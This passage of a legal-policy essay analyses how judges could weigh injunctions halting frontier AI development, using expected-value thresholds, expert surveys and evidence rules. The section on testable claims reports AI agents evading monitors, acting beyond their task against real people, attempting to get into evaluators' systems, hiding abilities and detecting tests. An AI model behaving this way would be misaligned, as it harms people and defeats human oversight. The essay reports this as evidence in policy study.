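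Any price based on small risks to individuals may also leave out what is lost when everyone dies at once, such as every language and all the people who might have been born. Traditional American tort law instead supports a lower price, because it awards nothing for death itself. Johnson noted that on this view a quick end to the world might cost nothing.

Some judges have refused to put a price on lives. In 1946 a federal appeals court considered coal mining that might make the ground sink under a railway. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes its statement that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The court was probably right about the mine, but "at whatever odds" brings back the problem of infinity. The judges did not order the railway to close, even though trains also kill people. A judge who compares deaths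 with a company's losses has to use some rate of exchange, and if she states it, the parties can at least challenge it.

### A one-year halt to frontier AI

The same method gives a very different result for AI, because the probabilities that people claim are much higher. Suppose a judge accepts a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. Where such a number could come from is a separate problem. The plaintiffs want an order lasting one year, until trial, and she estimates its effect in three steps:

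1. If the risk is spread evenly, about one percentage point falls in the year of the order.
2. The companies she can bind account for half of that year's risk, so a fully effective order would remove 0.5 points.
3. Developers outside the order use the year to catch up, which cancels half of the benefit and leaves 0.25 points.

The interim risk reduction is therefore 0.25 percentage points, one fortieth of the risk the plaintiffs will cite. Multiplying it by the value of everyone alive still gives about $281 trillion. If the plaintiffs have a 20 percent chance of winning, the expected loss from wrongly refusing the order is about $56 trillion. The judge should grant the order unless the halt would cost more than about $70 trillion, well over half of the world's annual economic output.

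The table shows how much this apparent swamping depends on the inputs. Each row changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Interim risk reduction (percentage points) | Cost of the halt above which the judge should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.25 | $70 trillion |
| Ten-year risk of 1 percent | 0.025 | $7 trillion |
| Ten-year risk of one in a million | 0.0000025 | $700 million |
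| Order reaches a tenth of the year's risk | 0.05 | $14 trillion |
| Rivals cancel 90 percent of the benefit | 0.05 | $14 trillion |
| Rivals add more risk than the order removes | below zero | refuse at any cost |
| Plaintiffs have a 5 percent chance of winning | 0.25 | $15 trillion |
| Each life valued at $1 million | 0.25 | $5 trillion |

Reasonable people could disagree about the dollar value of a life by a factor of ten or so, but they disagree far more about the probability of extinction. The plaintiffs' chance of winning also matters less than one might expect. Cutting it from 20 percent to 5 percent lowers the threshold by a factor of less than five, so a judge who relies on the formula alone could halt an industry on a claim that will almost certainly fail. A separate requirement that the plaintiffs be likely to win, like Florida's, prevents that.

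The effect of rivals is the only input in the table that can reverse the argument. If a halt gave the lead to a developer that takes fewer precautions, an order meant to reduce the risk of extinction would increase it. A larger claimed catastrophe would then strengthen the case for refusing the injunction. Plaintiffs who address only the size of the danger, and not what other developers would do during the year, omit the part of the calculation that could defeat their case.

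Suppose, only for illustration, that the halt would cost $1 trillion. With the other assumptions unchanged, the judge should grant the order if the ten-year risk is above about 0.14 percent, or one in 700. An estimate of 10 percent is far above that threshold and an estimate of one in 100,000 is far below it, so the size of the loss does not settle the AI case at every probability. But because the loss is so large, the plaintiffs can win on a probability that most people would call small.

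All these figures include everyone on Earth. If a Florida judge counted only the state's roughly 23 million residents, the threshold in the original example would drop from $70 trillion to about $200 billion. How far a state court should look beyond the state's borders is a question for the public interest factor, but the parties should state explicitly which people their totals include.

### Risk that comes back after the order

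The example also assumes that the order permanently removes the year's risk, but often it would only postpone it. If a collider can make dangerous black holes, it can still make them after a year's delay. An AI company might restart training the day the order expires, with better chips.

Postponing a death is worth much less than preventing it. Suppose the people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Someone who would have died this year but dies next year gains one of those years, or about a fortieth of what they would gain if the danger never returned. If the whole 0.25 points of risk returned a year later, the threshold would fall from $70 trillion to a little under $2 trillion. That is still a great deal of money, but a company's economist might claim that the halt would cost that much.

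A delay can prevent a catastrophe if someone puts the time to use. The trial might end in a permanent injunction, or researchers might find a flaw in the machine or a way to control the model. Brooks (2023) argues that a preliminary hearing is distinctive because the court can reconsider its decision later, so a judge should count the value of the choices that each ruling leaves open. Extinction would leave no choices, which favours a halt. But a halt can also close off choices if the defendant permanently loses its place to a competitor.

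Bray (2025) similarly argues in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* that these orders should protect the remedies a court can give at the end of the case. In an AI suit, the judge should therefore ask what the plaintiffs expect to happen by the time of trial. If they can name tests they would run or safeguards the company could finish in a year, she has some basis for treating part of the risk as prevented. If they expect the company to do the same thing a year later, she should treat nearly all of the risk as postponed.

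### When both sides claim lives

The defendant's harms may include more than lost income. An AI company could say that a halt would cause deaths by delaying new medicines. When both sides count deaths, the court can compare them without putting a price on a life. In the original example, the order would prevent 0.25 percent of 8.2 billion deaths, or about 20 million expected deaths, if the plaintiffs are right. If they have a 20 percent chance of winning, the judge should refuse the order when the halt would cause more than about 5.1 million deaths. That is roughly one in twelve of the world's annual deaths, so the company would have to show that a single year's delay does enormous damage to medicine.

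The company could claim a much smaller probability if it argued that the halt itself might lead to extinction, for example because humanity would face some other danger without help from AI. The judge could not resolve that argument when the losses were infinite, but if they are finite, she can compare the two risks directly. She should refuse the order if the halt would raise the chance of extinction by more than 0.0625 percentage points, or one in 1,600. A defendant can invent such a number as easily as a plaintiff can, so if the judge requires the plaintiffs to explain how a model could kill everyone, she should also require the company to explain how a year without a new model could do so.

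## Estimating a probability that no one can measure

In the last worked example, a one-year halt that cost $1 trillion was worth ordering if the ten-year risk of extinction was above about one in 700. To use that threshold, the judge needs an estimate of the risk. She can't get one by counting past cases, because nobody has built machines like these before.

Judges already estimate the chances of things that happen only once. The judge in the theatre case gave the preservation society a 40 percent chance of winning, although nobody had ever litigated that permit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgment, and the essay argues that they have no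 alternative when doing nothing is one of the choices. A judge ruling on a motion is in the same position, since refusing the order is also a decision.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Defendants in these cases tend to offer very small numbers. Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who defended the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that nobody should take such a number at face value. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has assumed that the calculation and the theory behind it are right. If either is wrong, the risk could be much higher, and experts make mistakes far more often than once in a billion times.

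They write the full probability as a sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the safety argument is sound. The expert's figure is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, that one argument in 1,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if this argument is flawed. The first part of the sum is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure. In their own example, Ord and colleagues also use one in 1,000 for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of one in a million.

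This is enough to change a ruling. In the earlier collider example, the judge refused the order at a risk of one in a billion but would have granted it at any risk above one in 125 million, so she would grant it at one in 10 million.

A flaw rate of one in 1,000 isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones, though they allow that physicists may make fewer errors. The paper supporting the claim that the Long Island accelerator could run safely for 500 million years needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. Two other researchers noticed and corrected a gap in the safety argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected risk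 estimate was lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

That is the main weakness of the method. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the machine dangerous, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what probability to use for a catastrophe if the argument fails. In the collider example, the judge should grant the order if that probability is above roughly one in 140,000 and refuse it if it is lower, but no witness could tell her which is the case.

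The method also seems to make even dropping a pencil look dangerous, since nobody can be completely certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This gives a judge a good reason to ask the plaintiff for a mechanism first, as the German court did. If the plaintiff has none, a flaw in the defendant's argument is no reason to expect disaster. If the plaintiff has one that experts take seriously, the judge should ask the defendant for a second, independent argument, because two independent arguments are much less likely to both be wrong than one is alone.

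The method matters less for AI, because no developer claims a risk of one in a billion and a small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10 percent. It may also favour the defendant, because the plaintiffs' arguments can be flawed too. Suppose their expert estimates a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If the judge thinks the expert's reasoning is as likely to be flawed as sound, and would put the chance at 1 percent if it is flawed, her own estimate should be 13 percent, the average of the two.

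### What survival so far shows

AI companies can point out that they have released many models without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Suppose the judge starts with even odds between two views: that each new model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, or that it carries none. The chance of five safe releases in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, under the first view and 100 percent under the second. After five safe releases, the probability of the first view therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.59 ÷ 1.59, or about 37 percent. It would take 28 safe releases to bring it below 5 percent.

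Even this probably favors the companies too much, because it treats the models as repeated trials of the same thing. The plaintiffs fear stronger models, and years of safe weak models provide little evidence about how stronger ones will behave.

In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the accelerator argument. Only survivors can look back on their record, so even if such experiments usually destroyed planets, anyone looking back would find that their own planet had survived. If that reasoning is right, a judge can learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from the fact that it hasn't happened yet. The reasoning doesn't apply to lesser disasters, such as an AI attack that kills 10,000 people, because plenty of people would survive to observe them.

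The collider's defenders were better off on both counts because they could point to cosmic rays, which have no equivalent for AI. Cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about a million collider experiments on Earth, and if each carried even a one-in-10,000 risk, a million safe ones in a row would be practically impossible. The evidence from white dwarfs also avoided the problem of survivors, since people on Earth would still be alive to notice if those stars had disappeared.

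### Which parts of the AI claim can be tested

The AI plaintiffs instead have an argument with several steps. For an AI system to escape control and kill everyone, it has to be able to do great damage, it has to act against its operators' wishes, and the people watching it have to fail to stop it. Researchers can look for each of these before any catastrophe, whereas on the critics' theories about the collider, nothing would go slightly wrong first. Ord and colleagues recommended checking theories in this way, by comparing any smaller and more common disasters they predict with what has happened.

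The best recent example is a prediction about monitoring. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a paper on how people were likely to lose the ability to oversee AI systems, then tracked the relevant properties in models it tested before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that monitors rely on. Recent models that researchers told to escape from weak simulated environments also got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. Unlike the collider's critics, the institute made a prediction that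 could have failed and that came true.

There is also evidence that AI systems act outside their instructions. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry. The institute also recounts another test, which staff had mistakenly made impossible to solve, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems but did no damage.

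The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems for dangerous skills in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the pace of development extraordinary.

Some test results support the sceptics. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage safety research, and confirmed no case of sabotage. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises the institute's December 2025 findings that some models could hide their abilities when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that any had spontaneously tried to do so or to copy themselves. Sceptics can fairly add that a model that escapes a test when told to has shown skill and obedience, rather than a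 tendency to escape unprompted. However, these results concern older models, and some of the 2026 incidents happened without anyone asking for them.

Both sides will also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They concluded in February, before the summer's incidents, that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at the level required, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely an escape was.

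How much an incident should raise the judge's estimate depends on how much more likely it would be if the plaintiffs' theory were true than if it were false. Suppose she starts at 50 percent and an AI agent breaks into another system. Her estimate should rise to 67 percent if such break-ins would be twice as likely under the plaintiffs' theory, but stay at 50 percent if ordinary bugs would cause just as many. She can ask each side's expert how likely the incident would be if the theory were true and if it were false.

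A newer problem is that a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use, and might behave well only because it detects signs of a test. Souly and colleagues examined how well models could make this distinction, in addition to looking for sabotage. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that developers have used models to debug the systems that test them, which would give a badly behaved model an opportunity to tamper with those systems.

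This brings back some of the unfalsifiability that testing was supposed to remove. If plaintiffs can treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deception, no test result can count against them. Before the hearing, the judge should ask their expert which test results would lower their estimate. The expert might lower it, for example, if researchers could read the model's internal workings and found no sign that it recognised the test. An expert who can't name any such result is in much the same position as the woman with the atto-quasar.

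### What the companies have said

The plaintiffs' most quotable evidence comes from the defendants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several examples. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

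The hearsay rule, which normally excludes statements made outside court, wouldn't exclude these statements, because a plaintiff may generally use a company's own statements against it and a chief executive speaks for the company. But Amodei's estimate is evidence against Anthropic, not against Google or Meta, so a judge with five defendants has to track which statements are evidence against which company.

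Admissions usually persuade because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true, but that reasoning is weaker here. An executive who says his product could end civilisation is also saying that it is very powerful, which may attract investors, and he may want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei's figure also has no time limit, and "catastrophically wrong" covers more than extinction. But executives see models that nobody outside their companies has tested. Their statements are strong evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, so a defendant would struggle to dismiss it as science fiction, but they are poor evidence that the right number is 25 percent.

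Researchers' warnings have some of the same problems but are sometimes more useful. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that the warning followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gave no percentage in that remark, but a judge whose order would last about a year needs to know the near-term risk more than the risk over the century.

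Developers' formal risk reports deserve more attention than interviews because they contain arguments that an opposing expert can challenge. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. That judgment depends on the report's argument being sound, and it applies to a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

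### Surveys and forecasting panels

A judge can find percentages in surveys, but the surveys measure different things. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An audience at a Harvard event on the subject later gave far higher numbers in response to nearly the same question, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

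In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Of the 24 risks they rated, they gave 18 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of its standing panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction).

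| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Mean 50.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030, if progress is slow | Median 0.08% |
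| The same experts | The same, if progress is rapid | Median 1% |
| The same experts | An AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

A plaintiff could quote the 21.5 percent next to the word "catastrophic" and leave the judge thinking of extinction. $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths at the value federal transport officials place on a life. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Their range of 16.9 to 26.4 percent is the uncertainty in the panel's average and doesn't show how much individual experts disagreed.

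Defendants will prefer the 5 percent median from 2023 to the 16.2 percent mean. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If the judge multiplies a probability by a loss and has no reason to trust one researcher more than another, the mean is the better number. But she may well have such a reason, since training neural networks doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction.

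Under the institute's forecasts, whether the judge should grant the order depends on how fast AI progresses. The one-in-700 threshold was for the death of everyone. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a tenth as bad, so its threshold is ten times higher, at about 1.4 percent over ten years, or 0.14 percentage points in the year of the order. Spread evenly over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, the slow-progress forecast comes to about 0.02 points a year and the rapid-progress forecast to about 0.22. With the other assumptions unchanged, the judge should refuse the order on the first forecast and grant it on the second. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, so the experts should testify partly about how likely that is.

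Sceptics can use the same panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Its members disagreed widely, which accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A judge offered the panel's forecasts can ask how its earlier ones have turned out.

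The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and participant selection among the known problems with expert surveys. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a researcher who worked on an earlier tournament said the team was surprised how much the public's answers about tiny risks depended on whether people gave probabilities or odds. The researcher expected a smaller effect among experts, but added that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

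Two other results from November 2026 add little. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. The models have learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is evidence of what they would do in the judge's place, but not of what probability they had in mind.

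### Getting an estimate into evidence

The plaintiffs will need an expert witness, because a survey can't be cross-examined. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, is based on enough facts, and uses reliable methods, applied reliably. Florida's courts have taken essentially the same approach since 2019.

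California's leading case on speculative expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants claimed that a botched clinical trial had cost it between about $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits. Its expert reached those figures by assuming that the company would have grown like the industry's leaders because it was just as innovative. The state's highest court held that the trial judge was right to exclude this as speculation, but added that judges must not exclude an expert merely because they find the other side's expert more persuasive. Under *Sargon*, a court might admit testimony from an AI expert who reasons from test results to a range of probabilities, but would probably exclude it from one who gives a figure of 10 percent and can't explain why it isn't 1 percent.

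A federal judge dealt with this problem in Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Musk wanted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify about the dangers of AI. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the existential risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years without a scientific basis. That is about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. Musk's lawyers answered that they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

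Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Russell's testimony on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found him qualified and let him testify that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, and she held that an expert can't simply pass on other people's statements. She also thought such unsupported probabilities would unfairly prejudice the jury.

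Musk's lawyer tried again before the 30 April session, but the judge told him, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold that trial one day. Russell testified the following Monday about cybersecurity, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) and the "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Musk lost for an unrelated reason, as the jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

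The April remarks were about a dispute over a charity's promises, though AI companies will cite them as proof that courts won't listen to talk of extinction. In a suit to halt AI development, the danger is the main issue. Unfair prejudice would also matter much less, because judges decide motions for preliminary injunctions without a jury. The written order is the bigger obstacle for plaintiffs, since its objection to borrowed numbers did not depend on relevance. Their expert should personally adopt an estimate and show how it follows from evidence.

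Evidence rules are looser before trial. The US Supreme Court observed in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that judges usually decide motions for preliminary injunctions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. In *Flynt Distributing v. Harvey* (1984), the Ninth Circuit let judges give some weight even to inadmissible evidence if that helps prevent irreparable harm before trial. California state judges rely mostly on written declarations at this stage and generally expect the contents to be admissible. A federal judge could therefore consider a survey that a state judge might exclude if nobody vouched for its methods. Admitting the survey doesn't make it more reliable, so a judge who is about to close down an industry for a year should probably be stricter than the rules require.

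A judge doesn't have to rely on the parties' witnesses. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets judges appoint their own experts, and section 730 of California's Evidence Code gives state judges a similar power. Court experts helped in the *Reserve Mining* litigation. In an AI case, the difficulty is finding an expert who understands frontier models and has neither worked for a developer nor campaigned against one. The judge could instead appoint two experts with opposite leanings and ask them to write down, before the hearing, what they agree on.

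## What a halt would cost, and the public interest

The $1 trillion cost of halting frontier AI for a year was an assumption in the worked examples. A company opposing the order has to prove a figure like that. It will probably also claim harms that are hard to express in dollars, such as deaths that better medicine would have prevented and the loss of a technological lead to a rival state.

### Revenue, investment and users

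The AI industry is large enough that a halt could plausibly cost $1 trillion. In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General put AI at more than a third of US market value. If that third is worth $20 trillion and a year's halt lowers it by 5 percent, shareholders lose $1 trillion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has claimed a possible market of $30 trillion. That is roughly what the company could earn by winning every customer it might serve, so the figure is a poor measure of the cost of one lost year.

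The companies' estimates of their losses will probably be too high. Both suits target new models, so the companies could keep selling their existing ones and would lose only the extra revenue that stronger models would have brought in. A fall in the share price already reflects those lost sales, so adding the two would count the same money twice. Anthropic would still owe payments on its roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, but it could use the chips to serve existing customers or test safeguards.

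Most people who rely on today's models would keep them, though Florida wants minors off ChatGPT. Legion LegalTech lost models it was already using, whereas the San Francisco order would only deny its developers an upgrade. An upgrade can matter for defence, however. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, a hospital defending its network with last year's model would be worse off if attackers got a newer one from a developer outside the order.

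### Deaths during the delay

In the earlier example, the judge should refuse the order if the halt would cause more than about 5.1 million deaths. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so 5.1 million is 30 days of deaths. A company would win if it could show that its next models would end nearly all disease and ageing and that the order would delay this by more than a month. No company is likely to prove that much, but some company leaders have made large claims. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

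Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

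(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relayed the argument in his newsletter (Clark (2026), *Import AI 445*), so the companies' lawyers will probably notice it.

A judge is deciding whether to delay a launch, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant than the 97 percent figure, which compares launching now with never launching. In that model, safety work during a delay reduces the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Under its basic assumptions, if the risk of extinction starts at 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls below about 7.8 percent. The order in the earlier example lowered the risk by 0.25 percentage points, far less than the required 2.2. A company could therefore accept the plaintiffs' 10 percent and still argue that the halt would lose more years of life than it saved.

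The plaintiffs have good answers to this model. It gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which implies more than three times as many deaths as actually occur. With the real death rate, the risk has to fall only to about 9.4 percent, though the order in the example would not lower it that far. The basic model also assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that its medical benefits arrive at once. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

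He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. This advice fits an order delaying deployment of a finished model better than an order stopping training.

### When the defendant's loss has no limit

Those figures count only people now alive, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if humanity could eventually settle the galaxies around our own, each second of delay would lose about 100 trillion potential lives.

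A company that put this number before a judge would be making a mistake. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year halt would be worth ordering if it lowered the risk by one in a billion.

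The company would do better to argue that the halt could itself cause a permanent loss. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance". Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules. If a dictatorship could use AI to make its power permanent, every later generation would live under it, so the loss, like that from extinction, would have no upper limit.

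CERN had no comparable argument. A year's delay might have cost it $900 million and postponed some knowledge about particles, but it would not have killed anyone, and no hostile state was about to finish a larger collider. Only the plaintiffs could allege an unlimited harm, so the danger was that their claim would outweigh everything else. In the AI suits both sides can allege one, and because comparing two infinite losses gives no answer, the judge has to ask how likely each is. A judge who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction should refuse the order if the halt would raise the chance of either by more than one in 1,600, the threshold from the earlier example.

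In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in one model becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Transformer describes how technology companies have used the race with China to lobby for lighter regulation. The danger may still be real, but this lobbying is a reason to want evidence of it from someone other than the defendant.

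### How long the lead would last

Brookings puts China's top models several months or more behind the best American ones. If the gap is six months, and leading American developers made no progress for a year while Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the Chinese developers would catch up halfway through the year and end it six months ahead.

Rivals might not keep up that pace. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Anthropic cites an estimate, reported by The Decoder, that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Developers who learn partly by copying the leaders would also slow down once there was nothing new to copy.

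Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States in AI. Plaintiffs can cite this testimony because an order halting development would leave the export controls on chips in place. But Chhabra was describing competition in which American companies kept developing AI, and better chips do little for a company's lead if a court has forbidden it to train stronger models.

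### One company or five

Florida's motion concerns only OpenAI. If the judge granted it, customers, investors and researchers could move to Google or to Anthropic, which Karpf considers already ahead. The San Francisco plaintiffs reduce this problem by suing five companies, though the order they seek would not cover Amazon or any Chinese developer.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of frontier development carries one percentage point of risk, that OpenAI accounts for 15 percent of it, and that competitors would take up 80 percent of the work OpenAI dropped. An order against OpenAI would then remove 0.03 points. If the five companies together account for 60 percent of the risk and outsiders would take up 30 percent of their work, the San Francisco order would remove 0.42 points, or 14 times as much.

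Substitution also reduces what the public loses. If OpenAI's customers switch to Anthropic, OpenAI may lose a lot of money while the customers lose little. If a competitor's model helps find the same drug just as soon, no patient waits longer. A company therefore can't fully claim both that rivals will do the work anyway and that the halt will deprive the world of cures. The judge should ask for one estimate of how much work would move to rivals, then use it to assess both the danger the halt would prevent and the benefits the public would lose.

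Bostrom warns that a pause can shift development to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. Chips and methods can also keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is faster and more dangerous.

Florida's own evidence makes it hard for the state to reply that an order would move work away from an unusually careless company. Walker and Lotz reported that the motion cites tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the July hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one company's failure. OpenAI has replied publicly that policy should apply to the whole industry. That is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI broke the law, but a much better argument that an order against one company would remove little risk.

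### Companies that ask for a slowdown

Florida argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the order. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote of the defendants in its motion, as Stan reported. The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to join the request.

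The argument has some basis. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models. According to Walker and Lotz, the company said it would resume only with more safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning better ways to make models do what their developers intend.

After making these statements and stopping work because of the danger, OpenAI can hardly call it imaginary. The pause also showed that OpenAI could stop for a time, and the judge can ask what that pause cost before she accepts an estimate for a year-long halt.

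Amodei wrote in his September essay that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This helps the plaintiffs argue that developers would use the time well, which would otherwise be hard to prove. If Amodei is right, a halt could prevent much of the risk rather than just postpone it. In the earlier example, that was the difference between a threshold of $70 trillion and one a little under $2 trillion.

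None of this is a concession that a court should halt one company. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators inside each company, common limits on companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also outlined legislation that month, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, far shorter than a halt until trial, before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

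A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer racing to slowing down alone, since its competitors could then overtake it. Asking for a new law also doesn't mean the company admits to breaking an existing one.

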